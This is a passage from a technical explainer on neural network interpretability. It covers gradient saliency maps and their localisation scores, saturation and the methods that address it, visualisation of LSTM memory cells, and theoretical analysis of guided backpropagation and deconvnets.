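|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 (saliency maps) | No | 15.2% | 46.4% | 63% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | Yes | 14.2% | 29.9% | 82% |

The 15.2% comes from a combination of two classifiers. If the localisation entry used only the deep network, with its error of 17.7%, the estimate rises from 63% to 65%. In either case, the saliency maps probably located objects slightly less well than the older system, and the lower overall error came from better classification.

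The maps were still far better than guessing. A box copied from another image of the same class and rescaled to fit is right 20.8% of the time on average. 63% is a good result for a method that needs no boxes and only one backward pass per class.

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily produce maps that locate objects better. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same kind of saliency map to the sixteen-layer VGG network, whose top-5 classification error was only 10.9%. The localisation error was 51.5%, higher than the error reported in 2013, though they measured it on a different set of images.

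### Why a map on the object does not show that the network used it

The contest compares a box derived from the saliency map with a box drawn by a person, not with what the network computed. Suppose a network recognises tennis balls by the white lines of the court. An accurate map would highlight the lines, and the contest would count the resulting box as wrong. A map that always highlighted the roundest object in the photograph would score well, even though it did not depend on the network.

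Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the same objection to scoring maps by boxes. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlighted the leaf the butterfly sat on. The leaf may have contributed to the prediction, since these butterflies often appear on leaves, but a test with boxes would count its pixels as errors.

The colour segmentation weakens the evidence further, because much of the box's accuracy comes from the photograph and the segmentation algorithm. Objects fill 35.8% of an ImageNet image on average, so the brightest 5% of pixels can easily fall within one. If they lie on a dog's face, GraphCut can extend the region to the rest of the dog because its fur has a similar colour. The box then fits the whole dog, although the map highlighted only the face.

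A saliency method could also find objects without depending on what the network has learned, for instance by highlighting strong edges. Later researchers tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the saliency maps changed.

Even a map that depends on the trained weights shows only the effect of small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated three possible causes of a strange map: a flaw in the method, odd behaviour by the network, and the unnatural images that the test itself creates. They therefore defined properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that satisfied them.

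### Saturation

One of these properties requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature receives a nonzero value. The plain gradient violates this rule wherever the output has levelled off, or saturated.

A function of two inputs shows that the problem goes beyond the gradient:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). It has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and its output is 1 − h. The two inputs could stand for a dog's face and its tail, and either would be enough for the full score.

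| x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1), the hidden unit receives −1, so its ReLU blocks the backward signal and both derivatives are zero. A small change to either input has no effect because the sum stays well above 1. Removing either input alone also leaves f at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that covering one part of a photograph at a time has the same weakness as the gradient, because the remaining part can keep the score high. A researcher has to change the inputs at the same time to discover that they matter together. The problem also affects gradients used to estimate the effect of switching off a unit.

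### Methods that followed

Between 2016 and 2017, researchers proposed several methods that start from the same derivatives but try to deal with saturation, with visual noise or with both:

- **Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero.
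- **Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline at that pixel.
- **SmoothGrad**, by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their saliency maps.
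- **Grad-CAM**, by Selvaraju and colleagues, works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each one by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its units, adds them up and keeps the positive values.

Gradient times input does not solve the saturation problem. At (1, 1) it multiplies each input of 1 by a derivative of 0, so both inputs still receive zero.

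Integrated gradients does solve the problem in this example. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, and f = min(1, 2α). Each derivative is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½ and each input receives ½. The two values add up to 1, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the values always add up to the difference in f between the two ends of the line.

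However, the result depends on the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 1), the function stays at 1, so both inputs receive zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel also receives zero because it does not differ from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues warn that any method that multiplies by pixel values will never highlight a black ball on a white background if black has the value 0. Multiplying by pixel values can also make a map look sharper merely because the photograph has sharp edges.

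SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the instability of the derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the derivatives with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly, although the classification stayed correct. An average over nearby images should be more stable than the derivatives at one image, so SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of copies with random noise added. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

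Noise of 15% hardly helps with saturation. At (1, 1), only about one noisy copy in a million would have a sum below 1 and therefore a nonzero derivative.

A smoother map is not necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues compared the methods by eye, and acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be central to the network's decision. Sarpong and Commey add that averaging the signed derivatives gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the photograph. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed network.

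Grad-CAM produces a coarser map, because the last convolutional layer of AlexNet or VGG has only 14 by 14 positions for the images that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On VGG, its top-5 localisation error was 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for the original saliency maps. As with those maps, more accurate bounding boxes do not prove that the method shows what the network used.

These methods can highlight different parts of the same photograph. In his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar applies three of them to a picture of a dog with a book, which a VGG network classified as a greyhound. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Nobody knows which pixels the network relied on, so the maps alone cannot show which method is right.

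### Use in 2026

Researchers still use most of these methods, mainly as baselines for new ones. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) evaluates the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and a later variant called Grad-CAM++. It reports that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad require 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, while Grad-CAM requires about the same amount. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also includes the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

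Papers use the name "plain gradient" for more than one calculation. For each pixel, *Playing the network backward* keeps the largest absolute derivative over the three colours, as Simonyan and colleagues did. *AGOP as Explanation* adds the absolute values, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 would receive 1.0 instead of 0.7.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, on convolutional networks and on the newer vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new version of integrated gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead changes how the classifier is trained, and treats the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the two standard methods to improve. *AGOP as Explanation*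 does not include gradient times input among its five standard methods, but Sarpong and Commey still recommend it as one of the sensible choices that need the least computation.

A method's use as a standard of comparison is weak evidence of how often people rely on it outside research. Bau wrote in 2024 that integrated gradients was probably the most widespread of the gradient-based visualisations and that Grad-CAM was widely used in practice.

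Slower methods are now much better at finding the regions that support a prediction. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that gradient methods do not directly measure the causal effect of image regions on the output. They divide the image into 64 regions and search for the combination that best restores the prediction when everything else is hidden. Because the search tests regions together, it can detect some of the joint effects that the gradient does not capture at (1, 1). A standard version of this search takes about 4,000 forward passes per image.

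## Observing the hidden states of recurrent networks

Unlike an image classifier, which processes a photograph in a single pass, a recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each step of a sequence to the next. Researchers can follow one of these numbers through a text and see where it changes. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991 with a network trained on an artificial language, and found activations that corresponded to grammatical relations such as agreement. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) applied the idea to networks trained on a novel and on source code.

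### How a recurrent network carries information forward

Their networks are character-level language models. At each step the input is one character, and the output is a probability for every character that could come next. The simplest recurrent network computes

h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1))

Here x_t is a list of numbers that identifies the current character, and h_t is the hidden state, a list of unit values. The weights W_x and W_h are the same at every step, and tanh keeps each unit's value between −1 and 1. The network calculates its prediction from h_t. Because h_(t−1) depends on earlier characters, a prediction can in principle depend on the whole preceding text.

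Standard recurrent networks rarely learn to use distant text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain that backpropagation multiplies the error signal by another factor at every step back in time. If each factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps. If the factors are above 1, the signal can grow exponentially.

Their solution, the LSTM, adds a memory cell c to each unit of the hidden state. Karpathy and his co-authors used this version:

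c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g
h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

- The forget gate f sets how much of the cell's old value remains. At 1 the cell keeps all of it, and at 0 it loses all of it.
- The input gate i sets how much new content enters the cell.
- The candidate g is that new content, a number between −1 and 1.
- The output gate o sets how much of the cell's value passes into the hidden state.

At each step, the network uses the current input and the previous hidden state to compute a forget gate f, an input gate i, an output gate o and a candidate value g for every cell. The three gates lie between 0 and 1. Along the cell state, backpropagation multiplies the error signal only by f at each step, so the signal hardly shrinks if f stays close to 1.

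*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants in 5,400 training runs. No variant performed significantly better, and the forget gate and the tanh output activation were the most critical parts. The experiment measured overall performance, not what individual cells store.

### A cell that tracks quotation marks

Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is a simple exercise to write down weights for a cell that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. In plain typed text, the same character opens and closes a quotation, so the cell has to switch on at one mark and off at the next. These settings achieve that:

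- f = 1 and o = 1 at every step.
- i = 1 at a quotation mark and 0 at every other character.
- g = tanh(10 · (0.4 − h_(t−1))), which is about 1 if the cell was off and about −1 if it was on.

For the string a"hi"b, starting from c = 0, the rounded values are:

| Character | h before | i | g | c | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| h | 0.76 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |
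| i | 0.76 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| " | 0.76 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between the quotation marks, the closed input gate blocks g, and the cell keeps its value of 1 however long the quotation is.

In a real network the gates only come close to 0 and 1, and small losses add up. Over 230 characters, a value of 1 would fall to about 0.10 with a forget gate of 0.99 and to 0.79 with a forget gate of 0.999. A cell can hold its value for that long only if its forget gate is extremely close to 1 or if new input through the input gate keeps restoring the value.

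### Colouring text by the value of a cell

It was not obvious that training would find such a solution. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters of almost pure prose) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters). The networks had one to three layers and between about 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters.

They then ran text through the best LSTMs, chose a cell and coloured each character by tanh(c), from red for −1 to blue for +1. Several cells followed a pattern that a person can recognise at once:

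- One cell had a high value at the start of each line and decayed slowly with every character until the next line break, so its value indicated the position in the line.
- One was on inside quotations.
- In the source code, one was on inside the parentheses after an "if", and another inside comments and strings.
- Another cell's value increased with the depth of the code's indentation.

The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Training had propagated errors back through only 100 characters, so no error signal could directly connect the two ends of that passage. Karpathy and his co-authors suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. The worked example makes this plausible, because a cell that holds its value for 50 characters can hold it for 230 by the same rule if its forget gate is close enough to 1.

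These were selected examples. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, or about 26 cells in a layer of 512. The other 95% may still have carried information, since a network can spread it over many cells so that no single cell shows a recognisable pattern. With hundreds of cells to search, some may also match a pattern by chance.

Karpathy and colleagues also examined the gates of all the cells, an analysis that does not depend on picking good examples. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and counted how often each gate was in each state on test text. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, and they interpreted the corresponding cells as keeping their values for very long periods. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell discarded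 its past at every step. No output gate was consistently open or shut. Gates in the first layer were saturated much less often than those in higher layers, and Karpathy and colleagues had no good explanation for this difference.

The threshold of 0.9 is too low to establish long memory on its own, because a cell with a forget gate of 0.9 loses more than half of its value in seven characters. The counts are consistent with cells that store information over hundreds of characters, but a gate at 0.91 counts the same as one at 0.999.

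### Whether the predictions depend on distant text

To measure the quality of the predictions, which a cell's colour does not show, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models. These models predict the next character from how often each character followed the same n characters in the training text, so their correct predictions use no information from further back. The table gives each model's cross-entropy loss on test text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct character. A lower loss means better predictions.

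| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux source code |
|---|---|---|
| 7-gram | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

Karpathy and his co-authors report a cross-entropy of 1.077 for a recurrent network on the novel, compared with 1.195 for the 20-gram model, and 0.84 compared with 0.889 on the source code. The 1.077 came from a GRU, a simpler recurrent network that has gates but no separate memory cell, and not from an LSTM, the kind of network whose cells they coloured. The best LSTM was almost as good. If the logarithms are natural, the recurrent networks gave the correct character a typical probability about 13% higher on the novel and 5% higher on the code. Their files were also much smaller, at most 11 megabytes compared with 3 gigabytes for the 20-gram model.

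Karpathy and his co-authors call this only weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back, partly because the n-gram models relied on a smoothing method intended for words. The table suggests another reason, since extending the n-gram model from 7 to 20 characters did not help at all on *War and Peace*. The recurrent networks may therefore have only made better use of the same recent characters.

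Among individual characters in the source code, the LSTM had its largest advantage on brackets and whitespace. On the novel, it was clearly better at predicting the line break, which occurs about every 70 characters. A 20-character window usually doesn't contain the previous line break, so a model limited to that window cannot count from it.

The most specific test measured how well the models predicted closing braces in C source code. Braces enclose blocks of code, and the opening brace can be hundreds of characters before the closing one. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces by this distance and calculated the average probability that each model gave them. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's performance stayed roughly constant, since the opening brace lay outside its window. The LSTM's advantage was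 large up to about 60 characters and then slowly declined.

One would expect this pattern if the LSTM used the opening brace. But the comparison is observational, and blocks of different lengths may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to delete the opening brace and measure whether the probability of the closing one falls.

The networks also failed to use much of the distant text that could have helped them. Karpathy and his co-authors counted a character as an error if the model gave it a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters of *War and Peace*. When it mispredicted the letters of "Mary" at the first mention, it almost always made nearly the same errors at the second, although the name had just occurred. About 6% of the errors were of this type. Better use of the last nine characters alone would have removed another 18%.

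A larger network mainly improved at short-range prediction, even though it had cells that could follow a quotation for 230 characters. The smallest LSTMs had about one twenty-sixth as many parameters, and the best of them made 44,000 more errors. An n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided 81% of those additional errors.

### Checking a pattern on more text

A coloured passage shows a cell on a few lines of text, and a pattern found there may not hold elsewhere. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built an interactive tool for checking it. A search with the tool has four steps:

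1. The user marks a span of text, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3.
2. The tool selects the cells whose value is at or above the threshold throughout the span. The user can also require that they are below it just before or just after the span.
3. The tool searches the dataset for other spans in which the same cells are on. It ranks these by the number of cells they share with the selection, and breaks ties in favour of spans where fewer other cells are on.
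4. It displays the 50 best matches, together with annotations such as parts of speech.

Users of LSTMVis can examine a group of cells together, whereas Karpathy and his co-authors coloured text by one cell at a time. Users can work with either the memory cells or the hidden state, though Strobelt and colleagues found the memory cells easier to work with.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four levels deep, where they knew the correct answer. When they selected text at the fourth level, several cells were active together, and the matches the tool found were other passages at that level.

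They then examined a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement" and required the cells to switch off at the last word, all the matches were noun phrases, although they began with different words. For "has invited", most matches were verb phrases, though the network had not been trained to recognise either type of phrase.

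Because fifty good matches do not show how many noun phrases lack the pattern, Strobelt's group worked outside the tool to compute which cells were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. When they projected these on-off patterns onto a plane, the two types of phrase formed largely separate groups. They state that the tool cannot confirm or refute a hypothesis and only provides clues for further analysis.

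Their experience also agrees with Karpathy's low estimate. In text and biological sequences, they rarely found single cells with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some of its cells switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Such music repeats more regularly than prose, which probably makes single cells easier to interpret.

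### Measuring the influence of single words

Other researchers studied which words affect the result, rather than what individual cells do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted the saliency map of Simonyan and his co-authors to text. A language network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Li's group used networks that classify the sentiment of a sentence, with 60 numbers per word, and differentiated the class score with respect to these numbers instead of pixels. For "I hate the movie", a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, all gave "hate" a high saliency. Saliency was more sharply concentrated on that word in the two LSTMs.

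A longer sentence exposed a flaw in the method. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network's saliency map highlighted the second clause and showed almost no saliency for the first, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues tested "though the plot is interesting" on its own, the network confidently classified it as positive. The negative classification must therefore have come from the first clause, despite its low saliency.

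This is the saturation problem again. If a tanh unit receives a sum of 3, its value is 0.995 and its derivative is about 0.01. The unit can carry a strong signal of negative sentiment to the end of the sentence while almost no gradient passes back through it to the word "hate". Li's group did not test this explanation, but they suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

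Deleting a word avoids the problem of small derivatives. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, defined an omission score for word i of a sentence S:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

Here h_end is the hidden state at the end of the sentence. A word has a score of 0 if deleting it leaves the direction of h_end unchanged, because the cosine is then 1. If deleting a word changes h_end from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the word's score is 0.2.

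One study used a network with two GRU pathways that process the same image captions. One pathway predicts a numerical representation of the photograph, and the other predicts the next word. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest omission score in the image pathway. The photograph that best matched the prediction showed a pizza on a plate when the caption was complete, but a table with dishes that looked like salad when "pizza" was removed.

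Across many captions, the image pathway was most sensitive to nouns, less to adjectives and still less to verbs. Omission scores in the language pathway were more even, and relatively higher for prepositions and words such as "the". The scores also depended on a word's role in the sentence. The same noun tended to score high as the subject and low after "and", as "baby" does in "a cow and its baby eating grass".

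An omission score is causal evidence about words because the researcher changes the input. However, it measures a change in the hidden state, not in the output, so it could be high even if the hidden state changed in a direction that the later weights don't pass on to the output. Deleting a word can also leave a fragment unlike any caption in the training data.

Kádár and colleagues also examined individual units by listing the phrases that activated each one most. In one caption, the activation of a unit in the image pathway was modest for "broccoli", fell during "on a", and was highest for "potatoes", a second food. They state that they assume high activation indicates importance, but they did not test this for these units. They plotted activation over time only for captions in which the unit's activation was in the top tenth of its range, so the plots do not show how the unit behaves in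 ordinary captions.

### Why a visible cell may have no effect

In the study by Karpathy and colleagues, the colours represent tanh(c), but the rest of the network receives only o · tanh(c). When the output gate o is closed, a cell can be strongly coloured yet contribute nothing to the hidden state. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the gate to protect other units from currently irrelevant memory contents.

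Some LSTMs have peephole connections, which Greff and colleagues describe as direct links from a cell to its gates. The equations above have none, so a shut output gate also keeps the cell's value from reaching its own gates. In the worked example, a shut output gate would break the quotation cell. With h stuck at 0, g would be 1 at the closing mark too, and c would rise to 2 instead of returning to 0.

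But a cell with a shut gate can still track quotations if it gets the information from another cell. Suppose cell A is the one in the worked example, and cell B copies A's hidden value from the previous step, using f = 0, i = 1 and g = tanh(10 · h_A). Inside a quotation, both cells have a value of about 1 and the same colour, except that B changes one character later. Suppose also that the score for a quotation mark as the next character is a weighted sum of h_A and h_B, and that no gate uses h_B. A researcher sets one cell to zero in the middle of a quotation and measures the immediate change in the score:

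| Cell | Output gate | Weight in the score | tanh(c) inside the quotation | Drop in the score when the cell is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| B, gate shut | 0 | 5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| B, weight zero | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |

The coloured text cannot distinguish these cases. Karpathy's gate statistics show that no output gate in those networks was shut almost all the time, so it is unlikely that the quotation cell's value almost never reached the rest of the network. The statistics do not show whether the cell's gate was open inside quotations, or how strongly later computations weighted its value.

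A cell whose gate is shut at one character may still be useful. The gate might open only at the end of a sentence, where a closing mark is likely and the stored value would matter. Researchers therefore need to measure a cell's effect over a whole passage.

Colouring text by the hidden state removes the uncertainty about whether the output gate lets a memory cell's value through. Karpathy did this for a network trained on Wikipedia and found a unit that was on inside web addresses and off elsewhere. Even then, the weights that follow may give the unit little or no effect on the output. Strobelt and colleagues preferred memory cells, whose values are easier to interpret but are one step further from the output.

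The comparison with n-gram models supports the claim that the network as a whole uses distant text, and the coloured passages show that some cells contain suitable information, but neither result connects a particular cell to a particular prediction. The line-length cell seems well suited to predicting line breaks, as Karpathy and his co-authors point out, but they did not switch it off to see whether those predictions got worse. Even that test could miss the cell's role, because two cells may store the same information, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already noted.

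Later researchers did intervene on individual cells, including a "sentiment neuron" in a model of product reviews and units that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Others returned to line length in transformers, which have largely replaced recurrent networks for text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They found that the model represents the character count along curved paths in its activation space, spread over many units instead of stored in one cell, and used interventions to check that the model relies on this count.

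The effect of such an intervention can change during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the part of its activations that would later represent the character count had no effect. As that representation formed, removing the same part increasingly damaged the predictions.

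## Mathematical analysis of what the backward pass shows

Every step of a backward pass follows a known formula, so researchers can prove some properties of the resulting image without experimenting on a trained network. These proofs are stronger evidence against the deconvnet and related methods than against the plain gradient, although the gradient also has limits.

### Three rules for the ReLU

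Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the gradient treat convolution and max-pooling layers in the same way. At max pooling, only the largest value in a neighbourhood affects the output, so the gradient goes to the position that the deconvnet's switch records. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient method passes the backward signal on if the ReLU's input in the forward pass was positive, and the deconvnet does so if the backward signal itself is positive.

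A year later, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two ReLU rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their method, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back only if both the signal and the forward value are positive. The table shows what each rule passes to the layer below.

| Forward value entering the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
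|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit with a forward value of 2 and a backward signal of −3 is on and lowers the class score. Only the gradient passes this negative signal back. If the forward value is −1 and the signal is 4, the unit is off, so a small change to it does not affect the score, but the deconvnet still passes the signal back. Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

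Springenberg et al. introduced guided backpropagation because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches, and without switches the deconvnet did not produce sharp, recognisable pictures from the higher layers. They reasoned that negative signals come from units that reduce the activation under study, so blocking these signals should leave a picture of what increases it.

"Striving for Simplicity" compared guided backpropagation with the deconvnet by adding max pooling to the trained network, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in a second network that had used max pooling during training.

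All this evidence concerned picture quality. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) likewise wrote that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest visualisations of the features important for classification. They compared the methods on two photographs and did not test whether those features were important.

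*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) interprets a variant of guided backpropagation as showing positive evidence. A pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is on and every derivative is positive. But a pixel can also support a class by suppressing a unit that counts against that class. If a patch of carpet lowers the activation of a "tennis court" unit, and that unit lowers the score for "pomeranian", then the carpet raises the "pomeranian" score. The two negative derivatives multiply to give a positive gradient, but guided backpropagation blocks the signal at the "tennis court" unit.

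### Pictures that hardly depend on the chosen unit

A backward pass depends on the unit where it starts and on information from the forward pass (the pooling switches and a record of which ReLUs were on). In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much each matters. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept its forward information fixed, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the starting layer was deep.

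This weakens the evidence from the displays of Zeiler and Fergus. The nine photographs are still evidence of what a feature map responds to, because they activate it more strongly than thousands of others. But most of the detail in the reconstructions next to them may come from the photographs themselves, and the claim that one feature map responds to grass relied on those reconstructions. It is uncertain how far the criticism applies to that case, because Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain the network that Zeiler and Fergus had used, and their own deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones.

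Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much the forward information reveals about the photograph. They trained networks to reconstruct an image from AlexNet's output together with the switches, the ReLU record, or both. The error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU record alone, and using both lowered it by another 15%.

They compared this to a well-known fact about the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomising the strength of every wave but keeping its phase, or position, leaves the image's edges recognisable. Switches and ReLU records similarly show where activations occurred but not how strong they were.

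Activation maximisation does not have this problem, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi. It starts from noise instead of a chosen photograph, and it runs a new forward pass after every change to the image.

### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation can reproduce the input image even in an untrained network. Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, with random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation produces approximately the input image for every class.

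The reason is visible in a single patch y of the image. Let w be a filter and v the weight that connects it to the class score. The filter responds to the patch if w·y, the weighted sum of the patch's pixels, is positive.

| Method | What one filter adds to the picture | Average over random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | v · w, if w·y > 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | max(v, 0) · w | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | max(v, 0) · w, if w·y > 0 | a positive multiple of y |

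For the gradient, the weight v is negative as often as it is positive, so the contributions cancel out on average and leave random noise. The deconvnet uses only positive weights but includes filters pointing in every direction, so they also cancel out. Guided backpropagation adds only filters that partly match the patch, with positive weights, so their sum points towards the patch.

A patch of two pixels with the values (2, 1) shows the effect. Suppose four filters respond to it, and their weights for two classes are:

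| Filter | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 1 |

The gradient is (−2, 2) for class A and points in the opposite direction, (1, −1), for class B. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights and gives (1, 1) for class A and (2, 0) for class B. Both lie within 27 degrees of the patch, although the classes have opposite weights for every filter. With many more filters, both results would move closer to the direction of (2, 1).

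Nie and colleagues identified three parts of the procedure and architecture that matter:

- **The ReLU in the backward pass** removes the negative signals that would otherwise cancel the positive ones.
- **Local connections** keep the number of filters manageable. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 values, and about a thousand random filters are enough to recover it well. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every value in the image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the picture was worse than that from a convolutional layer with 64 filters.
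- **Max pooling** makes the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a neighbourhood is usually positive, so the switches mostly select filters that responded to the patch. The match is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

Greater depth hardly changes the result. In a sixteen-layer VGG network with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient produced noise.

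During training, first-layer filters learn to detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the picture. Higher layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. The picture depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, but it shows which patterns pass through them regardless of which class the researcher chooses.

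Nie and colleagues' argument for trained networks is weaker than their theorem. They picked two units in VGG's first fully connected layer, found that their weights had similar distributions, and inferred that the backward pass from either unit produces almost the same image. But two units can have similarly distributed weights and still connect strongly to different feature maps.

Their measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and computed the distance between the two maps. In the trained VGG network, the average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than for the gradient. Other researchers' randomisation experiments are consistent with this result.

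In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two maps barely changed. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradient highlights pixels important for the class. But Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients fluctuate under tiny changes to the image even when the classification stays correct. The distance between gradient maps was also large in the network with random weights, where the maps are noise. The fact that the gradient changes with the class therefore does not prove that it highlights the right pixels.

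Mahendran and Vedaldi had included the plain gradient among the methods whose pictures barely change whichever unit is chosen, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. The difference may come from how they compared the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at a few pictures and saw the same foreground object highlighted each time, whereas Nie and colleagues compared maps pixel by pixel. Two gradient maps can both be bright on the same dog and still differ in most pixels.

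### How later layers lose their influence

One family of other methods also changes the backward rule, dividing the class score among the units of the layer below, then each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. Under the z⁺ rule, a unit divides its share in proportion to the positive contributions it received. If it received 6 and 2 from two units and −5 from a third, the first gets three quarters of the share, the second one quarter and the third nothing. A common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses this rule, as does deep Taylor decomposition.

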